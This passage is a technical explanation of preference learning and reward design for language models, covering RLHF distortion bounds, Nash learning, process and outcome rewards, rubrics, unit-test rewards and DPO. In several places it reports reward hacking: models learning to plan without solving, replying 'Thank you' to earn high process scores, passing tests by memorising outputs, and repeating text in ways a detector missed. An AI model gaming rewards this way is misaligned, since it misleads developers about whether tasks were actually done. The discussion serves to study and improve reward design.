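when there are many possible answers. If a user would choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. In the worst case, then, users get 43% of the average utility they could have had.

The proof uses a population whose labels contain no information. Suppose 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. With κ at 4.6, the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so every comparison comes out at 50%. The special answer has an average value of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, but an algorithm that has only these labels can't identify it.

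The guarantees depend on the method and on whether a KL limit keeps the policy near the reference policy. At κ = 4.6 they are:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.34, at most 5.50 | Grows exponentially with κ |

*Nash learning* treats training as a game between two policies and meets the lower bound exactly. RLHF with a KL limit can do much worse, because the labels may compare answers that the policy never has to choose between. For example, in a scaled-down version of Gölz and colleagues' construction, 96% of users value a popular answer at 1, a mild answer at 0.22 and a niche answer at 0. The other 4% value the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0. The niche answer beats the popular one 4.9% of the time, while the mild answer beats the popular one 4.6% of the time. If nearly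 all labels involve the popular answer, the reward model scores the niche answer above the mild one.

If the reference policy almost never gives the popular answer, the KL limit keeps that answer rare. The policy then picks the niche answer over the mild one, for an average value of 0.04 instead of 0.21. If labellers had compared the niche and mild answers directly, 70% of labels would have favoured the mild one.

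These are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited labels. The bad case for RLHF arises only when the labelled answers differ greatly from those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the reference policy produces the labelled answers, which is closer to common practice.

The lower bound also may not apply to every method if users give several labels each, since a method could then use patterns within one person's choices. It still applies to RLHF and Nash learning, which don't use these patterns. A developer who stores an anonymous user identifier with each label keeps the option of using a method that does.

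### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. In one version of this *distributional preference learning*, the model gives answer A a mean $m_A$ and a standard deviation $s_A$, and predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss has the same form as for an ordinary reward model. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, people should prefer A 92% of the time. If A's is 2, they should prefer it 69% of the time. The model can therefore explain disagreement by widening the spread as well as by narrowing the gap between the means.

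This lets a developer penalise controversial answers, for example by scoring each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution. With the wider spread, A then scores 1 − 2.33 × 2 = −3.7 and B scores −1.2, so training would favour B despite its lower mean.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. Labellers chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. In the table, the jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its scores matched human labels on harmless prompts.

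| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the 1% level | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories, using the 1% level | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

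The "categories" version learns a probability for each of several fixed scores. Learning a distribution did not reduce the jailbreak rate by itself. Both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model when the mean was the score, and only the cautious scoring helped. Cautious scoring lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points, which the researchers treat as negligible. They tested reward models but did not train chatbots on them.

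The method needs no labels beyond ordinary comparisons and adds little computation. It can also help a developer detect that something is missing. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the two together. However, the spread doesn't show what caused the disagreement, and penalising it suppresses useful answers along with harmful ones. In the college example, information about the Pell Grant would divide users sharply, so cautious scoring could remove it.

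### Separate rewards for separate criteria

If the dataset records which criterion each label used, a developer can fit one reward for helpfulness, $r$, and a separate cost for harm, $c$. The policy can then maximise a weighted difference,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r - w\,c\,]$$

or it can maximise helpfulness within a limit on harm:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,c\,] \le d$$

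Safe RLHF, a method of 2023, uses the second form. Suppose a chatbot receives a risky request and has three possible replies:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harm | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 4 | 6 | 2.2 | −2 | −14 |
| General advice with warnings | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | −1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each weight selects a different reply. Even with a weight of 1, raising the helpfulness of the full instructions from 4 to 8 would rank them first again, because enough helpfulness can offset any amount of harm in a weighted sum. A limit of 1 on each reply's harm would still select the general advice. But the formula above limits average harm, so a policy could stay within the limit by giving full instructions on one prompt in six and refusing the rest.

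With separate rewards, labellers must compare answers on a stated criterion, and labelling every pair on both criteria doubles their work. Setting a limit also requires a meaningful zero point, which comparisons can't provide, so labellers must judge some answers directly as acceptable or not. Training then has to run two learned models instead of one.

The developer still has to choose $w$ or $d$, and the labels contain no information about either. Differences in units make $w$ harder to choose. If labellers agree more about harm than about helpfulness, harm will show larger gaps, and $w = 1$ will give it more influence than the developer may have intended. The approach also can't account for criteria that nobody recorded, as when annotators read the same instruction differently. It also doesn't settle disagreement within a criterion, since people who agree to judge harm may still disagree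 about what is harmful.

### Different answers for different groups

A policy that treats all users alike has to compromise between people who want different things, but a chatbot with user accounts can answer them differently. Suppose half of the users assign a utility of 1 to response A and 0 to response B, and the other half do the reverse. Any policy that chooses between A and B without regard to the user has an average utility of 0.5, while one that gives each user their preferred response averages 1.

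*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies this idea to groups that can overlap, such as parents and people who work from home. Its algorithm keeps a separate policy for each group and mixes the policies of all the groups that a user belongs to. After each label, it updates every group that includes the labeller. In theory, it meets Gölz and colleagues' bound for all the groups at once. The number of users it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share.

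The first test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. It treated the ratings as true utilities and generated one comparison from each person in the training data. For the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table gives the distortion for whichever group fared worst.

| Policy | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
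| Same algorithm, everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Training one policy for everyone raised average welfare in the coffee test but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have done better with a coffee picked at random. Random choice did so badly with the sky answers partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

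The main results assume that people always choose the option they rated higher. The advantage over the other trained policies persisted when the researchers added noise to the choices, but with the heaviest noise, one version did slightly worse on coffee than the untrained policy. Both tests had only a few fixed options, which is very different from training a language model to write answers.

This approach requires knowing each user's groups, during training and afterwards, and that information may be sensitive. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data. A group's policy can also fail members whose tastes differ from the group's. Gölz and colleagues mention finer methods, including some that infer a hidden profile for each user from their labels and others that sort users into clusters and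 maximise the reward of the worst-off cluster. Personalisation suits matters of taste better than questions of harm, where other people bear the consequences of what a user wants.

### Replacing the score with a game

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every person is consistent, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% split for every pair.

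Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with one that reads two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the chance that people prefer an answer from policy π to one from a rival policy π′. The objective is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

so the best policy is the one that does best against its most effective rival. When both sides play it, neither can gain by changing, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*. Because the game is symmetric, this policy wins at least half the time against any other. In the cycle it gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to C two thirds of the time.

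As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and here it applies to both players:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that both players use the same policy at this equilibrium.

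Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better than a reward does. If the first group in the cycle grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33%, the fitted reward ranks A highest, and without a KL penalty the policy always gives A. If the second group grows instead, the policy always gives B. The equilibrium moves by about a percentage point. They also expect a pairwise model to depend less on which answers were in the training data, because it estimates each comparison directly.

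The labels are the same as for RLHF, but using them takes more computation. A reward model can find the best of 64 answers with 64 scores, while comparing every pair takes 2,016 judgements. Training also needs an opponent, so the paper's main algorithm has the current policy play against a blend of itself and the initial policy, which avoids storing old versions. On a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge, the best setting beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. The researchers say this doesn't show their method is superior, because the two policies learned from different kinds of model and neither was carefully tuned.

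Later work has mostly looked for versions that are stable and don't take too much compute. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that the simplest form of self-play may be unstable, and adds a step to stabilise it. This form is equivalent to an online version of the direct loss IPO. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to image generators and describes an extension to more than two players.

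Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed independent test in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They rebuilt a method called Direct Nash Optimization and tried it on two small language models in 2024. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers to a prompt, GPT-4o added its own and scored all six from 0 to 6, and the researchers trained the model on pairs of answers with clearly different scores. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as judge.

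| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 45.3% | 2,237 characters | 3,786 characters |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 characters | 7,506 characters |

GPT-4o provided the training scores, judged the results and wrote the responses used for comparison, so part of the gain may come from learning to write responses that GPT-4o scores highly. When larger open models provided the training scores instead, 62% of Llama's gain and 82% of Mistral's remained, though GPT-4o still judged the results. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and they caution that the theoretical guarantees don't carry over to the practical method.

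The scoring step also removes much of the original reason for framing training as a game, because GPT-4o gave each answer a single number and the training pairs for a prompt could therefore never form a cycle. The results support repeated training on fresh answers more than they support giving up scalar scores. Tsai and colleagues quote two figures from other work on the same benchmark: 42.6% for a game-based method with a true pairwise model, under a different setup, and 44.7% for SimPO, which keeps one score per answer, from a different starting model. These figures don't show a clear advantage for either approach.

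### Average welfare, majority choice and win rate

A more accurate model of pairwise preferences doesn't make the game's objective the right one. In the opening example, which has only two answers, the game without a KL penalty always picks A, as does the pooled reward. When C is added, the game still picks A, because A beats B 52.8% of the time and C 60% of the time, but the pooled reward picks B, which also has the highest average utility. If each person voted for their favourite answer, A would win.

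People who favour average welfare argue that the strength of a preference matters, as it does for the students who need the grant. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population. But averaging requires a way to compare the strength of preferences between people. The minority's 10-unit preference for B in the example depends on the assumption that both groups make errors at the same rate per unit. If the minority were more careful labellers, the same choices could come from a mild preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so a method that gives them less weight is sometimes safer.

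Majority choice avoids comparing how strongly people hold their preferences and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate them. But a narrow majority with little at stake can overrule a minority with a great deal at stake. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, in which case there may be no answer that a majority prefers to each of the others.

Win rate is practical because comparisons measure it directly, and the game always has a solution, even in a cycle. However, a win rate depends on the opponent. Xu and colleagues maximise the win rate against the reference policy instead of against the strongest rival. If the reference policy in the cycle gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the best policy is to always answer C, which wins 57% of the time, even though two thirds of people prefer B to C.

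Labels don't determine which of these goals is right. If every comparison splits 50–50, the data fit both a population in which one answer is worth more than twice as much as the others and a population in which all answers are equally good. Even a complete record of everyone's utilities would leave open whether a large benefit to 40% of users justifies a small loss to the other 60%.

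## Choosing between whole-answer, step-by-step, judged and checked rewards

Besides scores learned from human preferences, developers now train language models on scores for each step of an answer, judgements from another language model, and automatic checks such as unit tests. The training algorithm will maximise any of these rewards, so the choice between them depends on what each one measures.

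### Whole answers

A whole-answer reward model gives a finished answer one score. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes this score as representing "overall response quality, helpfulness, or alignment with desired behavior", which are three different things. Labellers have to judge the complete answer, because if they read only the first paragraph closely, training will mostly improve first paragraphs.

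For problems with a known answer, an *outcome reward model* learns from solutions marked right or wrong to predict the chance that a new solution is right. A score of 0.9 means a predicted 90% chance, whereas a preference score is meaningful only when compared with another preference score.

A *process reward model* scores every step, because faulty working can still lead to a right answer, and a wrong answer can come after many sound steps.

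### What a step label can mean

Let $x$ be the problem and $a_1, \dots, a_t$ the steps so far. A label on step $t$ could answer any of these questions:

$$\text{Is it correct?} \quad c_t = P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct} \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

$$\text{How likely is success from here?} \quad q_t = P(\text{final answer right} \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

$$\text{Does it make progress?} \quad q_t - q_{t-1}$$

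Correctness depends only on the solution so far, but the chance of success also depends on which solver finishes it, since a strong solver can recover from an error that a weak one can't. Progress is a kind of advantage that compares a step with what that solver usually achieves, whereas the optimal advantage compares it with the best possible action.

Suppose a solver has to work out how many eggs are left after a cook buys 4 boxes of 12 and uses 30. It starts with a 60% chance of finding the correct answer, 18. The chances in the table are invented.

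| Step | Correct? | Chance of success from here | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 4 boxes of 12 eggs." | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "4 × 12 = 48." | 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| "48 − 30 = 28." | 0 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| "So 28 eggs are left." | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.7 | −0.6 |

After the slip, the solver still has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer because it may notice the mistake. The last step follows from the one before, so a labeller who judged it in isolation would mark it correct. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) avoided this ambiguity in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* by asking people for the first major mistake and counting everything from there on as incorrect.

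*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward of a solution as the sum of its step rewards. A correct four-step solution to the egg problem would total 4 for correctness, 3.5 for chance of success and +0.4 for progress, which is higher than the wrong solution on all three. If the model opens the wrong solution with four more restatements of the problem, its totals become 6, 4.1 and −0.6, so it scores higher than the correct solution on correctness and chance of success, but not on progress.

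Padding adds nothing to the progress total because the intermediate chances cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (q_t - q_{t-1}) = q_T - q_0$$

At the end, $q_T$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the total is the outcome minus a constant. The bonuses that are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged work on the same principle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives that guarantee as a reason to use process reward models, but it covers only rewards that measure a change in some score, not sums of raw correctness scores.

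Which label to collect depends on what the developer wants from the model's working. If only the final answer counts, judging each step by its correctness can be too strict. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a model may need repetitive or even wrong steps to reach a solution. If people will read and rely on the working, as students do, each step has to be correct.

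### Outcome and process labels from 2022 to 2024

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison, on school-level word problems. Models supervised on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and models trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Using reward models to choose among 96 attempts lowered these error rates to 16.6% and 14.8%.

The models' working differed more. Human raters checked solutions that had reached the right answer for mistakes in the working. They found mistakes in 12.4% of these solutions from the best model trained directly on final answers, starting from a few examples, and in 3.8% from the best model trained with step labels. But the rate was also low, at 3.7%, for a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers, so good working could also come from good examples. The ratings were noisy, and the 12.4% would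 have been 2.1% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of many finished solutions. With 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions, the process model, trained on step labels, picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model, trained on final-answer correctness, and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two models had different training data, but process labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both, with labels supplied by a large process model.

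Their labellers marked a step *positive* if it was correct and moved towards the solution, and *neutral* if it was only correct. Treating neutral steps as good rather than bad changed the large process model's accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the distinction hardly mattered for choosing among finished solutions. It mattered more in an early phase of the project, when each solution continued from a step that labellers had approved. Many of these solutions became "endless sequences" of reasonable remarks that made no progress towards an answer.

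Setlur and colleagues applied the distinction in training by rewarding each step with its chance of success plus a multiple of its progress, which they measured with a separate solver called the *prover*. Using the model's own progress as the bonus gives the same update as outcome rewards alone. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can finish from almost any step and so registers no change. When they rewarded the chance of success under a strong prover, the trained model only rephrased the question. With a suitable prover, training two of Google's Gemma models was about six times as sample-efficient as with outcome rewards, and accuracy was over 7% higher. The weaker of the two provers they tried worked best for both models.

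### Step labels made by finishing the solution

Step labels from people are expensive, so developers often estimate them with *rollouts*. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of these attempts that reach the right answer estimates $q_t$. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) and several other works use these estimates to train a model of step correctness, which is a different quantity from $q_t$.

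Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, examined the consequences in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They ran eight completions per step and counted the step as correct if any of them succeeded. Under this rule, the slip in the egg problem, which has a 20% chance of recovery, would count as correct 83% of the time. On a hard problem where a sound step leads to success only 5% of the time, all eight completions would fail 66% of the time, and the sound step would count as wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes both errors and notes that wrong steps pass more often when models go back and correct themselves.

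Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on step labels from people, from an AI judge and from rollouts. ProcessBench tests how well a model agrees with human experts, who marked the first faulty step in each solution. Its F1 score, out of 100, balances accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

| Source of step labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers when picking one of eight |
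|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The three models rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The test of picking one of eight solutions scores only final answers, which are what rollouts predict, while ProcessBench measures how well a model finds mistakes in the steps. A developer who used only the first test would choose the model that is worst at finding mistakes. The differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three models.

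How to combine step scores into one score also depends on what the label means. Correctness scores can be multiplied, or the lowest can be used as the score for the whole solution. When the scores are chances of success, Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last one. Multiplying them would give the correct egg solution 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.54, penalising it because success was uncertain at earlier steps.

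### Training on step rewards in 2025 and 2026

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the sum of its step scores, using a process reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' correctness labels. Training collapsed after 25 updates. Planning steps scored well and attempts at solving risked low scores, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

They then made the value of a solution depend on its worst step. In the egg problem, the wrong solution would score 0 on correctness with or without the padding. Training stayed stable for longer with this change, and the model reached the same accuracy as with checked answers after about 30% as many updates. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

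| Starting model | Before training | Step rewards | Checked answers | Step rewards, plus checks on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Mixing the two rewards gave the best results for every model, though each result comes from the best saved version of a run. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixture beat checked answers alone by 5 points, but one test accounts for 4.5 of them. This model's improvements over its starting version also may not reflect the quality of the rewards, since *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even when the rewards are random or wrong.

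Training with step rewards alone still failed eventually. The model began to reply "Thank you" or nothing, and the process model scored these replies highly because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the lack of a solution afterwards doesn't lower the score. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which trained models received rewards above 0.9 from a process reward model while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

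*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) limits this damage by comparing wrong solutions only with each other. One tidy but wrong solution had a process score of 0.736, while the wrong solutions to that problem averaged 0.643, so it received a bonus proportional to the difference, 0.093. On a standard mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74.9%, against 69.7% with outcome rewards and twice as many attempts per problem. However, when every attempt at a problem is wrong, the process scores alone decide what the model learns, so it may learn to produce tidier wrong solutions.

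### Spreading one label over many tokens

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, but a label usually covers the whole answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and gives every token in answer $i$ the same advantage, as *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) sets out:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

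Suppose six of ten solutions to the egg problem are right. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each token in a right solution gets +0.82 and each token in a wrong one gets −1.22. The tokens in the correct line "4 × 12 = 48" also get −1.22 whenever a later mistake makes the solution wrong.

With enough samples, this averages out. If 90% of the solutions containing that line end well, its average credit is 0.9 × 0.82 − 0.1 × 1.22 = +0.61. The slip averages −0.82 and the restatement 0. Spreading the label evenly therefore assumes that the same choices appear in enough answers with different endings, not that every token was equally good. Most sentences in a long answer appear in only one sample, so the credit for any one of them is mostly noise.

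The usual form of GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 400 tokens then gets a quarter of the per-token penalty that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so training can favour longer wrong answers.

Some methods learn a separate reward for each step or token from whole-answer labels. PRIME, described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), derives step rewards this way. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines outcome supervision as revealing only the total reward for an answer. If a four-token answer earns 1 point, each token could be worth a quarter of a point, or the last token could be worth the full point. Only labels on other answers that share some of the tokens can distinguish between these possibilities.

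An outcome reward model can also score a partial solution. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict at every token whether the finished solution would be labelled correct, so a score partway through estimates the chance of success. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that such models' predictions agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels used in training. They warn that this may be specific to the problems they studied.

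### Judges that write reasons

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes an analysis before giving a score or preference. An *AI judge* can be an ordinary language model instructed to do the same. *V1* (2026) instructs its judge to act as a contest grader, describe its checks and then rate the final answer from 1 to 10, where 10 means "certainly correct" and 5 means "uncertain/borderline". This scale measures the judge's confidence that the answer is correct, so a 5 doesn't mean the answer is half right. A developer who treats the rating as a measure of quality will reward the model for sounding certain.

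Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores on ProcessBench of 61.9 for GPT-4o, 87.9 for o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, and 73.5 for their own 7-billion-parameter process model. The two judges, GPT-4o and o1-mini, date from 2024, so the gap between them is more informative than the scores themselves. It suggests that a judge's ability at the task matters a great deal, and a judge may be less reliable on the hard problems where the developer most needs help.

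Judges can also report errors that don't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier to find errors in whole mathematical proofs, then adds a second check on whether the reported errors are real. This is meant to reward sound proofs, which matching a final answer can't do. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a judge only for predicting the outcome correctly, on the expectation that its written checks of the steps will also improve. This should work when the steps determine the outcome, but the judge isn't rewarded for flagging faulty working that reaches a right answer.

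### Rubrics

A rubric divides the judgement into criteria $c_j$, each with a weight $w_j$. A person, a judge or a program decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward can be the weighted average:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to treat a burn, and the rubric gives 3 points for advising cool water, 2 for saying when to see a doctor and 1 for plain language. An answer that doesn't say when to see a doctor but meets the other two criteria earns 4/6 = 0.67. An answer that meets all three criteria but also recommends butter earns full marks. If the developer adds a fourth criterion, "recommends nothing harmful", with a weight of 3, the butter answer earns 6/9 = 0.67.

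*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that checking a known answer is a special case of scoring with a rubric, where the rubric has only one criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining checked rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss.

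Agreement with people has two parts here. People may agree with a judge on whether an answer meets each criterion and still prefer a different answer overall, because the rubric leaves something out or has the wrong weights. A developer should therefore compare both the separate verdicts and the total with human labels. (Keeping separate rewards for separate criteria leaves the weights open until later.)

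### Automatic checks

A program can compare the final answer with a known correct one and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) describes the share of unit tests passed as a typical reward. A unit test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

Checked rewards don't depend on anyone's taste, but a test suite measures only whether the code passes the tests. A function meant to sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three sorted lists. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, code that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9, even if the tenth covers the only case the user needs.

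Uesato and colleagues trained a model on final answers to mathematics problems and used no reward model to choose among its attempts. Human raters found mistakes in 19.8% of its solutions that reached the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that such flawed solutions were more common on harder problems, and that every process model they tested from other groups caught fewer than half of them.

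Training can push a model towards flaws that a checker misses. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, with doubled step rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly. The checker passed them, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving zero reward to answers with detectable repetition didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

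### Adding rewards on different scales

A developer may want code that passes its tests and that people also like to read. Adding the test result to a preference score combines two different units. A preference gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% majority, so adding 1 for passing the tests makes working code worth no more than a style improvement that 73% of people prefer.

Here are four answers to one prompt. The last column is the sum of the two rewards, each first normalised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

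| Answer | Preference score | Passes tests | Raw sum | Sum after normalising each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.34 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.45 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.55 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2.34 |

Summing the raw rewards ranks A first, although its code fails. Normalising each reward before summing ranks both working answers above A. Normalising after summing, as GRPO does, would still rank A first.

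*FLOORA* (2026) found the problem in a small language model that designs floor plans. Without normalisation, the preference score grew much larger than the scores from the automatic checks, and the plans did substantially worse on geometry and function. Moderate normalisation fixed this, but setting the scale higher made the plans worse again. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports the same effect in image generators, where the reward with the larger spread dominated. Normalising each reward first improved faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5% and a preference score by 3.5%.

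Normalisation gives the rewards equal spread, but not necessarily the right importance. It also enlarges trivial differences. Preference scores of 3.00 and 3.01 for two answers become −1 and +1, as far apart as a pass and a fail. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) normalises two extra rewards within each batch but then multiplies them by 0.1, so that its main measure of quality still has the most influence. If passing the tests is a requirement, the developer can use the preference score only to rank answers that pass.

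| Form of reward | Label required | Objective it supports | Common mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer preference | Which complete answer is better | Answers people prefer | Labellers judged only part of the answer |
| Outcome | Whether the final answer is right | Right answers | Faulty working earns full marks |
| Step correctness | Whether this step is correct | Sound working | Summing pays for padding |
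| Chance of success | How often a named solver succeeds from here | Choosing where to continue | Developer reads it as correctness |
| Progress | Change in that solver's chance | Right answers with faster learning | Solver too strong or too weak to show a change |
| Token-level | Whole-answer label, spread or split | Same as the whole-answer label | Too few samples to separate good tokens from bad |
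| AI judge | Verdict on a stated question | What the judge can recognise | Confidence taken for quality |
| Rubric | Whether each criterion is met, plus weights | The listed qualities | Important qualities missing from the list |
| Automatic check | Known answer or test suite | Passing the check | Passing without doing the task |

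## Training a model directly on labels without a separate reward model

*Direct alignment methods* don't use a separate reward model, but the developer still has to decide what a label means, because each method's loss is based on a different interpretation.

### Deriving DPO

The best-known direct method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from a paper of the same name by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023). It starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective of two-stage RLHF, here written in full:

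$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy affects only the second term, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

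A developer can't use this solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, π, gives the loss for a label that prefers $W$ to $L$:

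$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(W \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(W \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(L \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(L \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the *implicit reward*. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 20% of the time and B 10%, and the policy being trained gives A 30% and B 5%. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.41 and −0.69, so the policy predicts that 75% of labellers prefer A. With β = 0.1, the same policy predicts only 53%, and it would have to move much further from the reference to match a 75% majority.

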